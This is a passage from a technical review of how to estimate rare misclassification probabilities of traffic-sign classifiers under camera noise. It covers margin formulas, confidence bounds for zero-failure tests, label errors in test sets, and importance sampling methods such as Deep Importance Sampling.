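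Most studies of classifiers don't model the camera. They take a finished image and add Gaussian noise to each colour value independently, even in neighbouring pixels. The noise has the same standard deviation in dark and bright pixels, and its level doesn't depend on the light in the scene. It is also added on top of the camera noise already in the photograph.

The estimation methods do not depend on this simplification. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, describe the usual alternative, which is to draw independent Gaussian numbers and transform them into noise with the desired distribution. A developer who has measured the camera can build brightness, correlation and gain into that transformation.

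### The margin formula

An image can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per colour value. The space for the winning GTSRB network, for example, has 6,912 dimensions. The classifier labels images in one region of this space as 20 signs, and images in another as 70 signs. Noise moves the point, and the label changes if the point crosses into a region with a different label. An image's margin d is the distance to the nearest point where the label changes, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

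Suppose the boundary near the image is flat, like a wall. Noise moves the image in a random direction, but only movement straight towards the wall can bring it across. If every value receives independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, the movement in that one direction is also Gaussian with standard deviation s. The classifier is wrong when this movement exceeds d, so:

local failure probability = Φ(−d/s)

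Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses the same relation in reverse, to calculate the margin from the error rate.

With d = 1 and s = 0.20, the boundary is 5 standard deviations away and the failure probability is about 2.9 in 10 million. With s = 0.25, it is 4 standard deviations away and the probability is about 3.2 in 100,000. So 25% more noise causes about 110 times as many failures, and 5% more noise (s = 0.21) more than triples the probability at s = 0.20. Anyone who quotes a local failure probability this small has to know the noise level to within a few per cent.

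The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, even though noise in 6,912 values moves the image a long way. The total distance is typically s × √6,912, or about 17 when s = 0.20, while the boundary is only 1 away. Nearly all of that movement is parallel to the boundary, so it does not bring the image closer to crossing. A deliberate change of 1 straight towards the boundary is enough to reach it, which is why tiny deliberate changes fool classifiers that tolerate heavy random noise.

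The formula still holds for correlated noise if s is the standard deviation of the noise in the direction of the boundary. Suppose the decision depends on the average redness of the 100-pixel patch. Demosaicing roughly doubles s in that direction, so a boundary that would be 5 standard deviations away under independent noise is only 2.5 away. The failure probability becomes about 6 in 1,000, more than 20,000 times the figure for independent noise. If the decision instead depends on the difference between adjacent pixels, correlation makes the noise partly cancel, and a test with independent noise overestimates the failure probability.

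### Where the formula breaks down

Structural engineers have long used the same calculation, called the first-order reliability method, for bridges and slopes. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) explains that Gaussian noise is equally likely in every direction and less likely at greater distances, so the method starts from the nearest failing point, which is also the most likely one. *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025) warns that the method loses accuracy when the boundary curves strongly or when there are several nearest failing points. Both conditions are plausible for a neural network.

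An extreme case shows how much curvature can matter. Suppose the classifier is right everywhere within a distance of 1 from the image and wrong everywhere beyond it. The margin is still 1, but noise with s = 0.20 moves the image a distance of about 17, so practically every noisy copy is misclassified, while the flat formula would give a misclassification rate of 2.9 in 10 million.

Real boundaries are far less curved than that, but the effect of a slight bend accumulates over thousands of dimensions. If the boundary bends towards the image and each direction along it raises the failure probability by only 0.05%, 6,911 such directions together raise it about thirtyfold. A boundary that bends away from the image makes failures rarer than the formula predicts. Engineers can correct for curvature with a quadratic approximation, which *Adaptive design of experiment via normalizing flows for failure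 probability estimation* (2023) lists alongside the linear one, but this requires knowing the curvature in all those directions.

Ford and colleagues checked how flat the boundaries are in networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles) and ImageNet (larger photographs in many more classes). For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used an attack that follows the network's gradient to search for the nearest misclassified image. Most of the distances they found were close to those expected for a flat boundary.

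Two similar distances can give very different failure probabilities. In one ImageNet example, with s = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda image as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula puts the boundary with "poodle" at a distance of 0.246, but the attack found one at 0.189, about 23% nearer. With the attack's distance, the formula would predict a failure probability of 0.9%, nine times the true figure. At 5 standard deviations, the same 23% difference would make the prediction about 200 times too high. The experiment also tested only boundaries 2 to 3 standard deviations away, so it gives little evidence about their shape at 5. The formula helps explain why failures become rare so quickly, but it is too unreliable to supply the number in a safety case.

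The panda also illustrates the problem of several wrong classes. When the researchers let the attack target any wrong label, it found "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024. If the boundary were flat, noise would make the classifier label the panda an indri 38% of the time. That may happen, or the indri region may be so small or sharply curved that noise seldom lands in it. The distance alone isn't enough to tell which is true, so one has to count how many noisy copies are labeled indri.

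A sign classifier with 43 classes has up to 42 boundaries around each image. If they are all flat, adding up their separate probabilities gives an upper limit:

local failure probability ≤ Φ(−d₁/s) + Φ(−d₂/s) + … + Φ(−d₄₂/s)

A boundary slightly further away than the nearest one adds little to the probability of misclassification. At 6 standard deviations it contributes about 1 in a billion, compared with 2.9 in 10 million at 5. But if the boundaries with three other speed limits all lie about 5 standard deviations from a 20 sign, the nearest-boundary formula underestimates the total by up to a factor of three. Using a separate term for each boundary avoids this and also lets a developer give more weight to misreading a 20 as a 70 than as a 30.

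### Averaging over images

Because a few bad images dominate the overall failure probability, it is far less sensitive to the noise level than the figure for a single good image. Suppose 99% of images have a margin of 1 and the remaining 1%, perhaps of faded or distant signs, have a margin of 0.4:

| | s = 0.20 | s = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images with margin 1 | 2.9 in 10 million | 3.2 in 100,000 |
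| Images with margin 0.4 | 2.3 in 100 | 5.5 in 100 |
| All images together | 2.3 in 10,000 | 5.8 in 10,000 |

The overall misclassification rate grows by a factor of only 2.5 when the noise rises by a quarter, because the images that cause most failures were already close to the decision boundary. Moving the other images further from the boundary would hardly change the overall rate, so a developer would do better to find out what the images close to it have in common.

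Measurements show the same unevenness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, tested a standard CIFAR-10 network by randomly changing each colour value by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. For images that the network classified correctly without noise, an average of 2.36% of the noisy copies were misclassified. Yet about 90% of these images failed at most 1% of the time. They contributed at most 0.9 of the 2.36 percentage points, so the remaining 10% of images caused at least three fifths of the failures.

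Tit and colleagues conclude that simple random testing can often measure the overall misclassification rate, because a few fragile images make it fairly large. The local failure probability of a good image may be far too small to measure this way and calls for special methods.

### Sign classifiers with simulated camera failures

Experiments on traffic signs have mostly studied a wider range of camera problems than sensor noise alone. *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures* (Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2022) covers 13 kinds of camera failure, including dirt, ice, a broken lens, dead pixels, wrong brightness and failed noise reduction. The researchers simulated these failures in 103 configurations on German, Belgian and Italian sign images and tested three standard networks.

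On undamaged GTSRB images, the best single network classified 99.35% correctly. Stripes across the image reduced accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Combining the outputs for three images of the same sign restored 100% accuracy on the GTSRB for six types of camera failure, including blur, dirt and dead pixels. It helped much less with noise, brightness, ice and broken lenses. All three images had the same failure at the same strength, so when the failure was severe, the extra images were not much easier to read than the first.

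In *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers* (2023), the same group added damaged images to the training data. One of the ordinary networks, InceptionV3, had collapsed to random guessing on the GTSRB at a noise level of 0.6, on a scale that ran up to 5. After the new training, the accuracy of the classifiers stayed above 90% at noise levels below 1. They also improved on undamaged images:

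| Dataset | Test images | Errors before | Errors after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German (GTSRB) | 12,570 | 82 | 0 |
| First smaller dataset | 1,159 | 46 | 9 |
| Second smaller dataset | 2,505 | 7 | 3 |

Atif and colleagues offer an explanation for the improvement, based on a tool that highlights which parts of an image influence the label. In the examples they examined, the retrained network relied on a few strong features, while the ordinary one used many weak features scattered across the image.

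The researchers merged the signs into eight or nine broad categories by shape, colour and content, so the count of zero errors presumably ignores any confusion between limits of 20 and 70. Reading the number is harder, and it is the task that matters for speed. Even for the broad categories, 12,570 images without an error are too few to show an error rate as low as 1 in 100,000.

The damaged test images also came from the same 103 configurations as the damaged training images, so the experiment shows that networks can learn to handle failures their developers anticipated. When the team trained networks on one kind of failure at a time, using the Italian signs, the largest gain on damaged images nearly always came from training on the matching kind. For example, adding dirty images to the training set raised the lowest accuracy on dirty images from 74% to 96%.

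The simulated noise also does not closely resemble a camera's. Atif and colleagues used speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel by a random factor. Its standard deviation grows in proportion to brightness, while that of shot noise grows with the square root of brightness. Their noise levels can be used to rank classifiers, but they do not correspond to a particular ISO setting or night. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) describes the CURE-TSR dataset, which can also be used to rank sign classifiers. It has about 2.2 million images in 14 classes and covers 12 difficult conditions, including noise, each at five levels of severity.

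### Benchmarks of random noise

Zhang and colleagues compare training methods on a much larger scale, with 229 networks and seven datasets, though none of traffic signs. Two of the methods are particularly relevant here. One adds random noise to the training images. The other, adversarial training, searches for the small change to each image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered images.

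They conclude that adversarial training generally gives better protection against random noise, even though its purpose is to resist attacks. Their measure, however, leaves out images that the network already gets wrong without noise, and adversarial training creates more of those. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all images that a network classifies correctly both without noise and, on average, with it. For one network design on CIFAR-10:

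| Training | No noise | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.08 | Noise up to 0.12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 94.9% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |

Training with random noise performs better than adversarial training at the two lower noise levels but worse at the highest. The better choice for a car therefore depends on how much noise its camera produces. A network that misclassifies 16% of clear images is a poor choice for a camera that mostly takes clear images, even if noise barely affects its accuracy on the rest.

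The failure rate also depended on the type of noise. At a nominal level of 0.08, the standard network failed on 24% of noisy copies with uniform noise, 38% with Gaussian noise and 39% with Laplace noise, which produces more extreme values than Gaussian noise. The similar Gaussian and Laplace results fit the margin formula, because movement towards the boundary is the sum of small contributions from thousands of values, and such sums are roughly Gaussian whatever the distribution of the individual values. Uniform noise probably caused fewer failures because its standard deviation is smaller at the same nominal level.

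Testing at a single noise level doesn't show how error grows as noise increases. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) raise the standard deviation of the noise in steps of 0.01 and plot the error for handwritten digits and several medical datasets. They fit an S-shaped curve to the results, which shows roughly where the error starts to rise steeply. They measure the squared error of the network's output probabilities, averaged over all the inputs, so a handful of badly misread images would barely change the result. The curve can help the developer of a sign classifier choose which noise levels to examine, but the developer would still need to estimate the rare failures at each level separately.

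## Counting failures in random tests

Monte Carlo testing is the most direct way to estimate a failure probability. A developer runs n random trials, for example by adding fresh noise to an image each time, and counts the failures, k. The estimate is k/n. This black-box method needs no assumption about the shape of the decision boundaries, but it requires many trials.

### The cost of a precise estimate

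If the failure probability is p, the failure indicator (1 or 0) has variance p(1 − p), and the average over n independent trials has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

The approximation holds when p is small. Since np is the expected number of failures, the precision of the estimate depends on how many failures the test produces. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 100 failures. If p is one in a million, that takes about 100 million trials, and halving the error would take four times as many.

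Even then, the estimate has roughly a one in three chance of being off by more than 10%, because the relative error is only one standard error. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculate that estimating a probability of one in a million to within 10% at 95% confidence takes about 380 million trials, while estimating it to within 50% takes 15 million. They recommend a margin between those two. Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, calculate that the 10% margin takes about 480 million trials. The formula that Arief and colleagues use gives 2 billion, because it relies on an inequality that also covers quantities far less well-behaved than a count of failures.

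Whether so many trials are practical depends on how long each one takes. A computer that classifies 10,000 small images a second can process 100 million noisy copies of one sign image in under three hours. If the failure probability is one in a billion, reaching the same precision takes about 116 days for that one image. If each trial is a simulated drive that takes a minute, 100 million trials take 190 years of computing time.

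Testers can also record how close each trial came to failing and extrapolate to actual failures. Ahn and colleagues tested this with extreme value theory, a standard way of extrapolating the tail of a distribution. They found that counting failures may need fewer trials for the same accuracy, even for probabilities as low as one in a million. Their result concerns distributions in which extreme values are relatively common, so it may not carry over to a classifier's scores under Gaussian noise, but it is a reason to distrust extrapolations that have not been checked against a count.

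### What zero failures show

If a test produces no failures, the estimate k/n is zero, and so is the standard error calculated from it. Taken literally, this would mean that the classifier certainly never fails. Doctors face the same problem with complications they have not yet seen. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 warning by Hanley and Lippman-Hand that observing no events does not justify concluding that there is no risk.

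An upper confidence bound is more informative. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The bound is the value of p at which such a lucky run has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the failure probability p is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. This is the earlier formula for test time, with trials in place of hours. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the exact requirement as 2,995 trials. A limit of one in a million requires about 3 million trials, compared with the 100 million needed to estimate p with a 10% relative error. The test needs fewer trials because it only has to show that p is below the limit, not how far below.

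A zero-failure test is also hard on good classifiers. One with a true failure probability of 1 in 3 million, three times better than required, would on average fail once in 3 million trials, and so has only a 37% chance of passing. A developer can make the test fairer by allowing a few failures and running more trials. Each row below gives the same 95% confidence that p is at most one in a million:

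| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a classifier three times better than required passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0 million | 37% |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 53% |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 74% |
| 10 | 17.0 million | 97% |

The developer has to choose the row before the test starts. A developer who begins with the first row and starts again after each failure will eventually get 3 million consecutive clean trials from almost any classifier. A classifier with a failure rate exactly at the limit would need about 20 attempts on average.

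### Intervals from a few failures

When a test produces k failures, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval gives a range for p. Its upper end is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the value at which k or more would. For 1 failure in 100,000 trials, the estimate is 1 in 100,000 and the 95% interval runs from about 2.5 in 10 million to 5.6 in 100,000. The ends differ by a factor of about 220, so a single failure gives only a rough idea of even the order of magnitude of p. A safety case usually needs only an upper bound, and putting the whole 5% on that side lowers the bound to 4.7 in 100,000.

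The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs here from below zero to 3 in 100,000. A failure rate cannot be negative, and the upper end is about half that of the exact interval.

Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, simulated tests of an event with a probability of one in a million and counted how often each kind of 95% confidence interval contained the true value. The Wilson interval is a popular refinement of the textbook interval.

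| Expected failures | Textbook | Wilson | Exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| 30 | 93.1% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| 100 | 94.5% | 94.9% | 95.5% |

With 5 expected failures, the textbook interval misses the true probability 13% of the time instead of 5%. Nearly all of these misses are dangerous because the whole interval lies below the true probability, which happens when the test produces two failures or fewer. Bai and Lam recommend the exact interval when the confidence level has to be guaranteed, and Wilson's otherwise. For a margin of 40%, McGrath and Burke find that the exact interval needs about 40% more trials than the others, or 34 million instead of 24 million when the failure probability is one in a million. For a safety case, the guarantee seems worth the extra trials, at least when they are easy to run.

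Some other methods with a guarantee need far more trials to establish the same limit. In a simulation with a failure probability of 10% and 200 trials, *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) reports an average upper bound of 14.3% from the exact method and 18.7% from Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound. The gap is much wider for rare events. If no failures occur, establishing a limit of one in a million takes about 1.5 trillion trials with Hoeffding's inequality and 3 million with the exact method.

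Since nobody knows p in advance, it is hard to choose n so that enough failures will occur. Bai and Lam also study testing until a fixed number of failures has occurred. The textbook interval then contains the true value about 95% of the time even with 5 failures, because the test can no longer end with too few. They consider it reliable at around 30 failures. However, the test may run for years if the classifier is very good.

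### The Bayesian estimate

A 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, which is far larger than one in a million. Ahn and colleagues note that a pessimistic reader could assume certain failure in those 5% of cases, and would then put the risk above 5% however well the test went. They suggest making the chance of error about as small as p itself. For a one in a million chance of error, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 13.8, so about 14 million clean trials are enough, compared with 3 million for a 95% bound. But the reader's assumption is too pessimistic, since a classifier that always failed could not get through even one clean trial.

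A Bayesian calculation takes this into account by weighting each possible value of p according to how well it fits the results. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution for p before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the average value of p after k failures in n trials is

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

For 1 failure in 100,000 trials this gives 2 in 100,000, twice the simple estimate. For no failures in 3 million trials it gives about 1 in 3 million.

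Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, apply this to traffic signs. Their network missed 10 of the 480 images of construction signs in the GTSRB test set, or 2.1%. The formula gives 11/482, or 2.3%, with a 95% interval of 0.9% to 4.4% for the share missed. They suggest planning for the upper end of the interval. They also widen the interval to reflect doubts about the network's confidence scores and the coverage of the test data, but acknowledge that the rules for widening it still need empirical checks.

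The uniform prior is equivalent to adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the results. A prior worth a failures and b successes gives the estimate (k + a)/(n + a + b). After 100 real failures, it hardly matters whether a is 1 or 0.5, another common choice. With no failures, the numerator is just a, so 3 million trials give an estimate of about 1 in 3 million for a = 1, 1 in 6 million for a = 0.5, and 1 in 300 million for a = 0.01. An upper bound is safer to quote. With the uniform prior and no failures, p has a 95% probability of being below a limit of almost exactly 3/n, the same limit as in the rule of three.

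A developer may have good reason to use a more optimistic prior, such as one based on test results from an earlier version of the classifier. If that prior is equivalent to 1 failure in 10 million trials, then after 100,000 trials of the new version without a failure, the estimate is about 1 in 10 million and comes almost entirely from the prior. A reviewer should ask what the estimate would be without it.

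### Dependent or unrepresentative trials

All these formulas assume that the trials are independent and sampled from the conditions of use, that the labels are correct, and that nobody has tuned the system on the test data.

When a computer adds fresh noise to one image each time, the trials are independent by construction. But using such trials to estimate the overall failure probability can give an upper bound that is too low. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 noisy copies of each of 1,000 images, and 1 image in 10,000 shows a sign so faded that noise flips its label half the time. The overall failure probability is then at least 5 in 100,000, but there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 images shows such a sign. The test may then produce a million trials without a failure, and the rule of three would wrongly give an upper bound of 3 in a million. Drawing a new image for every trial avoids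 this.

Recorded images of the same sign are not independent either. Herd and Burton's 480 images show 16 physical signs, with 30 images of each. If all 10 misses came from one sign, the evidence would be closer to 1 failure in 16 trials, which gives an exact interval of 0.2% to 30%.

The result of a test can depend on what counts as one trial. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) examined a detector that finds cars with LiDAR (a laser sensor that measures distance) on two driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. They tested whether the share of false detections stayed below a limit when conditions changed, for instance from clear weather to rain. When they counted every frame as a trial, they could show that the detector exceeded some limits in rain and at long range. However, they consider it necessary to count each continuous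 recording as one trial, because the frames within it are related. With that count, neither dataset was large enough to show that the detector met any of the target limits.

The frame-based results also show the effect of testing in conditions that differ from use. A setting that met the limit in clear weather did not always meet it in rain. More trials in clear weather would not have revealed this, because they would only have narrowed the interval around the clear-weather failure rate.

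### Testing on the same data twice

A developer who finds 10 failures in a test, retrains the network on those images and repeats the test may well find no failures. The second result shows that the network has learned those 10 images, but reveals little about how it handles other images.

Testing several versions makes it more likely that at least one passes by chance. If 20 classifiers all have failure rates exactly at the limit and fail independently, each has a 5% chance of passing a zero-failure test, but the chance that at least one passes is 64%. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers systems that their developers have already calibrated to pass.

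The simplest correction is to divide the allowed 5% chance of a wrong conclusion by the number of candidates. *ShiftGuard* (2026) does this for image classifiers that may decline to answer, where the candidates are rules for when to decline. Showing that one rule fixed in advance has an error rate of at most 5% takes 59 trials without an error. With 315 candidate rules, it takes 171. At a limit of one in a million, the same correction raises the requirement from 3 million trials to almost 9 million. That many trials is feasible, but the correction works only if the developer counts every version tried, including those abandoned early.

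Checking the results repeatedly during a test causes a similar problem, because each check is another chance to stop when the results happen to look good. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) give a bound that stays valid however often the developer checks. It covers a narrower quantity, the chance that the next trial reveals a kind of failure not yet seen in the test. They developed it for AI agents and tried it on records of coding agents, where it was tighter than simple bounds based on Good–Turing, a method for estimating the chance of meeting an unseen species.

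Such a bound could help a developer decide when to stop looking for new kinds of traffic sign misreading. The developer would still need the failure probability, because known failures can recur. If the developer retrains the network during the test, the earlier trials will have tested a different classifier.

Noise tests have an advantage here because a computer can generate new noise for every version at almost no cost. Taking new photographs of signs costs much more, so developers are more likely to reuse old ones.

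### Wrong labels in the test set

A test set with wrong labels makes even a perfect classifier appear to fail. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong and the classifier's true failure probability is one in a million, a test on 100 million images will show about 100,000 false failures and 100 real ones. Subtracting the expected number of false failures doesn't help, even if the developer knows the rate of wrong labels exactly. The actual number of false failures varies between tests with a standard deviation of about 316, which is more than the 100 real failures the developer wants to measure.

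One wrong label in 1,000 would be a good result for a public dataset. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* estimates an average of 3.3% wrong labels across ten widely used test sets, and 6% in the ImageNet validation set. The lowest rate was 0.15%, for the handwritten digits of MNIST, according to *Labeling Errors Everywhere*, a summary of the study. If the GTSRB test set were as good as MNIST, about 19 of its 12,630 labels would be wrong. A network with 99.7% accuracy on that set makes about 38 apparent errors, so half of those could be labeling mistakes.

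Label errors vary widely between driving datasets. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had at least 11 people label each object in four datasets and compared the results with the original labels. Wrong classes amounted to 0.1% of the original labels in Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and 2.6% in KITTI. Missing objects were far more common, at 8.4% in Cityscapes and 57.4% in KITTI, although the KITTI figure includes areas that its creators deliberately left unlabelled. If a sign is missing from the labels, a correct detection can be counted as false, and a failure to detect the sign can go uncounted.

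A developer can check by hand every image on which the classifier and the label disagree. At ten seconds each, the 100,000 apparent failures above would take about 280 hours. This removes the false failures but doesn't find images where the label and the classifier share the same error, as when both give 80 for a faded 30. To find those, someone has to relabel a sample of the images on which the two agree, and a sample of a few thousand is too small to rule out a rate of such errors near one in a million.

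This limit applies mainly to the overall failure probability. To estimate a local failure probability, the developer only has to check the label of one image, because all 100 million noisy copies share that label.

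## Importance sampling

Estimating a local failure probability of one in a billion by counting takes about 100 billion trials, and the classifier works correctly in nearly all of them. Importance sampling can need far fewer because the tester draws more of the noise patterns that cause failures, then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. A few hundred trials can sometimes replace hundreds of millions, but the method can also give an estimate that is far too low, with no sign of the error in the results.

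### Weighting the failures

Suppose a tester draws a certain noise pattern 1,000 times as often as the camera would produce it. Each failure from that pattern should then count as only a thousandth of a failure. Write p(x) for the likelihood of a noise pattern x under the noise model, and q(x) for its likelihood under the distribution that the tester samples from. The importance weight of x is

w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

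The failure probability is the average of the failure indicator over p. Multiplying and dividing by q turns this into an average over q:

failure probability = Σ 1{x fails} p(x) = Σ 1{x fails} w(x) q(x)

For continuous noise, integrals replace the sums. The tester draws n patterns from q, runs the classifier on each, adds up the weights of those that fail, and divides by n:

estimate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) 1{xᵢ fails}

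The average of this estimate over many repetitions is the true failure probability, as long as q can produce every failing pattern. The choice of q then affects only how widely the estimate varies. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2026) describes the ideal q, which draws only failing patterns, in proportion to their likelihood under p. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, and one trial would give the exact answer. But constructing this distribution requires already knowing the failure probability and every failing pattern, so testers approximate it.

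Computing the weights requires a formula for p. Gaussian noise has one, and a tester who turns Gaussian numbers into realistic camera noise can compute the weights from the original numbers. But nobody can write a formula for how likely a car in use is to take a particular photograph, such as one of a faded sign, so importance sampling suits local failure probabilities much better than overall ones.

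### Moving the noise to the boundary

Take an image with a flat decision boundary 5 standard deviations away. Only the movement z towards the boundary matters, and the classifier fails when z exceeds 5, which has a probability of 2.9 in 10 million. The tester now draws z from a bell curve centred on 5 instead of 0. Half the trials fail, and each failure has the weight

w(z) = exp(12.5 − 5z)

A failure at the boundary counts as 3.7 in a million, and one at z = 6 counts as 2.5 in 100 million. The average over all trials, counting those that don't fail as zero, is about 2.9 in 10 million.

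For a bell curve centred on c, the number of trials needed for a 10% relative error is

100 × (exp(c²) × Φ(−5 − c)/Φ(−5)² − 1)

This gives:

| Centre of the sampling distribution | Share of trials that fail | Trials needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (Monte Carlo testing) | 2.9 in 10 million | 350 million |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 20,000 |
| 5 | 50% | 570 |
| 6 | 84% | 900 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 46,000 |
| 10 | practically all | 120 million |

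Moving the centre to the boundary makes the test about 600,000 times as efficient. Moving it to 10 loses nearly all of that gain, even though almost every trial fails. Most of those trials land deep in the failure region, where real noise almost never falls, and the few near the boundary carry very large weights. A high share of failures therefore doesn't show that the sampling distribution is good.

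The same calculation works for an image with 6,912 colour values. The tester centres the noise on the nearest misclassified image instead of the original one. In every direction parallel to the boundary, p and q are identical and cancel out of the weight. A large number of dimensions is therefore not a problem in itself if the boundary is flat and the tester knows its nearest point.

### Dominating points

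A vehicle can misread a 20 sign as a 30, a 70 or a stop sign. Noise centred on the nearest image that it reads as a 70 will seldom produce one that it reads as a 30, so the tester needs a centre for each region of failures. The usual choice is a set of dominating points, each the most probable failure in its region.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) defines a set of dominating points geometrically. When the noise is independent and equally strong in every image value, each failing point a has a plane that passes through it at right angles to the line from the original image to a. The point covers every failure on the far side of that plane. A set of dominating points covers every failure, and removing any point would leave some failure uncovered.

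An image surrounded by 42 flat boundaries has at most 42 dominating points. A boundary that curves around the image needs more, because each plane covers only a small part of it. A spherical boundary centred on the image would need infinitely many.

Arief and colleagues prove that sampling from a mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each dominating point, is efficient under certain conditions. The number of trials needed then grows with a power of the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the failure probability, rather than with 1/p itself, as in Monte Carlo testing. The proof requires the complete set of dominating points.

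### What happens when one is missing

Suppose the classifier fails when z is above 5 and also when z is below −4. The second region is closer to zero and much more probable, so the true failure probability is 3.2 in 100,000. A tester who has found only the first region centres the sampling on 5 and runs 10,000 trials. The estimate is about 2.9 in 10 million, which is about 110 times too low even though its apparent relative error is only 2.4%.

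More trials won't help, because the chance that any one of them lands below −4 is about 1 in 10 billion billion. If a trial did land there, its weight would be at least 100 trillion and the estimate would exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. The estimate is correct on average only because the average includes these results above 1, which no tester will ever see.

The calculated relative error can't reveal the problem because it reflects only how much the observed weights vary. Arief and colleagues showed this with a two-dimensional example that had two dominating points and a failure probability as low as 4 in a trillion trillion. They used the cross-entropy method, which starts with an easier version of the failure and shifts the sampling distribution step by step towards the real failure. The method settled on one of the two points and gave half the true probability, yet the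 reported relative error was below 1% in the cases where failure was less rare.

Search methods can keep finding the same kind of failure in realistic systems too. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a commercial self-driving truck with noise in its perceived position of a nearby vehicle. Random noise caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. A search based on reinforcement learning caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, but tended to repeat a similar noise pattern. A generative model trained on the most dangerous patterns caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more varied and involved more probable noise. The researchers wanted to find failures and did not estimate a rate. For estimating one, those nine collisions would be a better guide to where to sample than the search's many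 similar ones.

A tester can repeat the search from different starting points or with a different method. If the new search finds a region the first one missed, the earlier estimate was too low, but finding nothing new doesn't rule out a region that both searches missed.

### Deep Importance Sampling

Arief and colleagues developed Deep Importance Sampling (Deep IS) in 2022 to find dominating points for systems whose failure regions are unknown. It has six steps:

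1. Collect inputs, and label each one according to whether the system under test fails on it.
2. Train a small neural network, the surrogate, to predict these labels.
3. Find the dominating points of the region where the surrogate predicts failure.
4. Centre a copy of the original noise distribution on each dominating point, and mix the copies in equal shares.
5. Draw new inputs from this mixture, and run the real system on them.
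6. Weight each failure by p(x)/q(x), where q is the mixture, and average over all the trials.

Step 5 uses the real system to determine which trials count as failures, so the surrogate's prediction errors don't directly enter the estimate. But if the surrogate misses a failure region, the mixture may have no centre near it, and the estimate can be too low without any warning.

Step 3 relies on the surrogate's simple structure, in which each neuron outputs either its input or zero, whichever is larger. If we knew which neurons output zero, the whole network would be a linear formula and the nearest failing point would be easy to calculate. A mixed-integer program uses a yes-or-no variable for each neuron to represent whether it outputs zero, and a standard solver searches for the combination that gives the failing point closest to the original image. After finding each point, the method adds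 a constraint that excludes everything the point covers, then searches for the next one until no predicted failures remain.

The surrogate for traffic signs had 72 neurons, in layers of 32, 16, 8 and 16. With one yes-or-no variable per neuron, there are almost 5 billion trillion combinations, although a solver can rule out most of them without checking each one. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) applies this kind of program to the network under test itself, which avoids the surrogate's errors but makes the program much larger for a realistic image classifier.

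### The traffic sign experiment

The researchers tested MicronNet, a compact sign classifier that gets 98.7% of the GTSRB benchmark right. They used images of 32 by 32 pixels, with one value per pixel, or 1,024 values. From each class they took one image that MicronNet classified correctly, and added independent Gaussian noise to every pixel. Arief, Cen and colleagues, in *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*, an earlier conference version of the work, give results for two noise levels:

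| Standard deviation of the noise | Estimated misclassification rate | Monte Carlo trials for a 10% relative error | Deep IS trials for the same error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 8.6 in 10,000 | 90,239 | 44,204 |
| 0.2 | 2.04 in a million | 18,181,798 | 418,983 |

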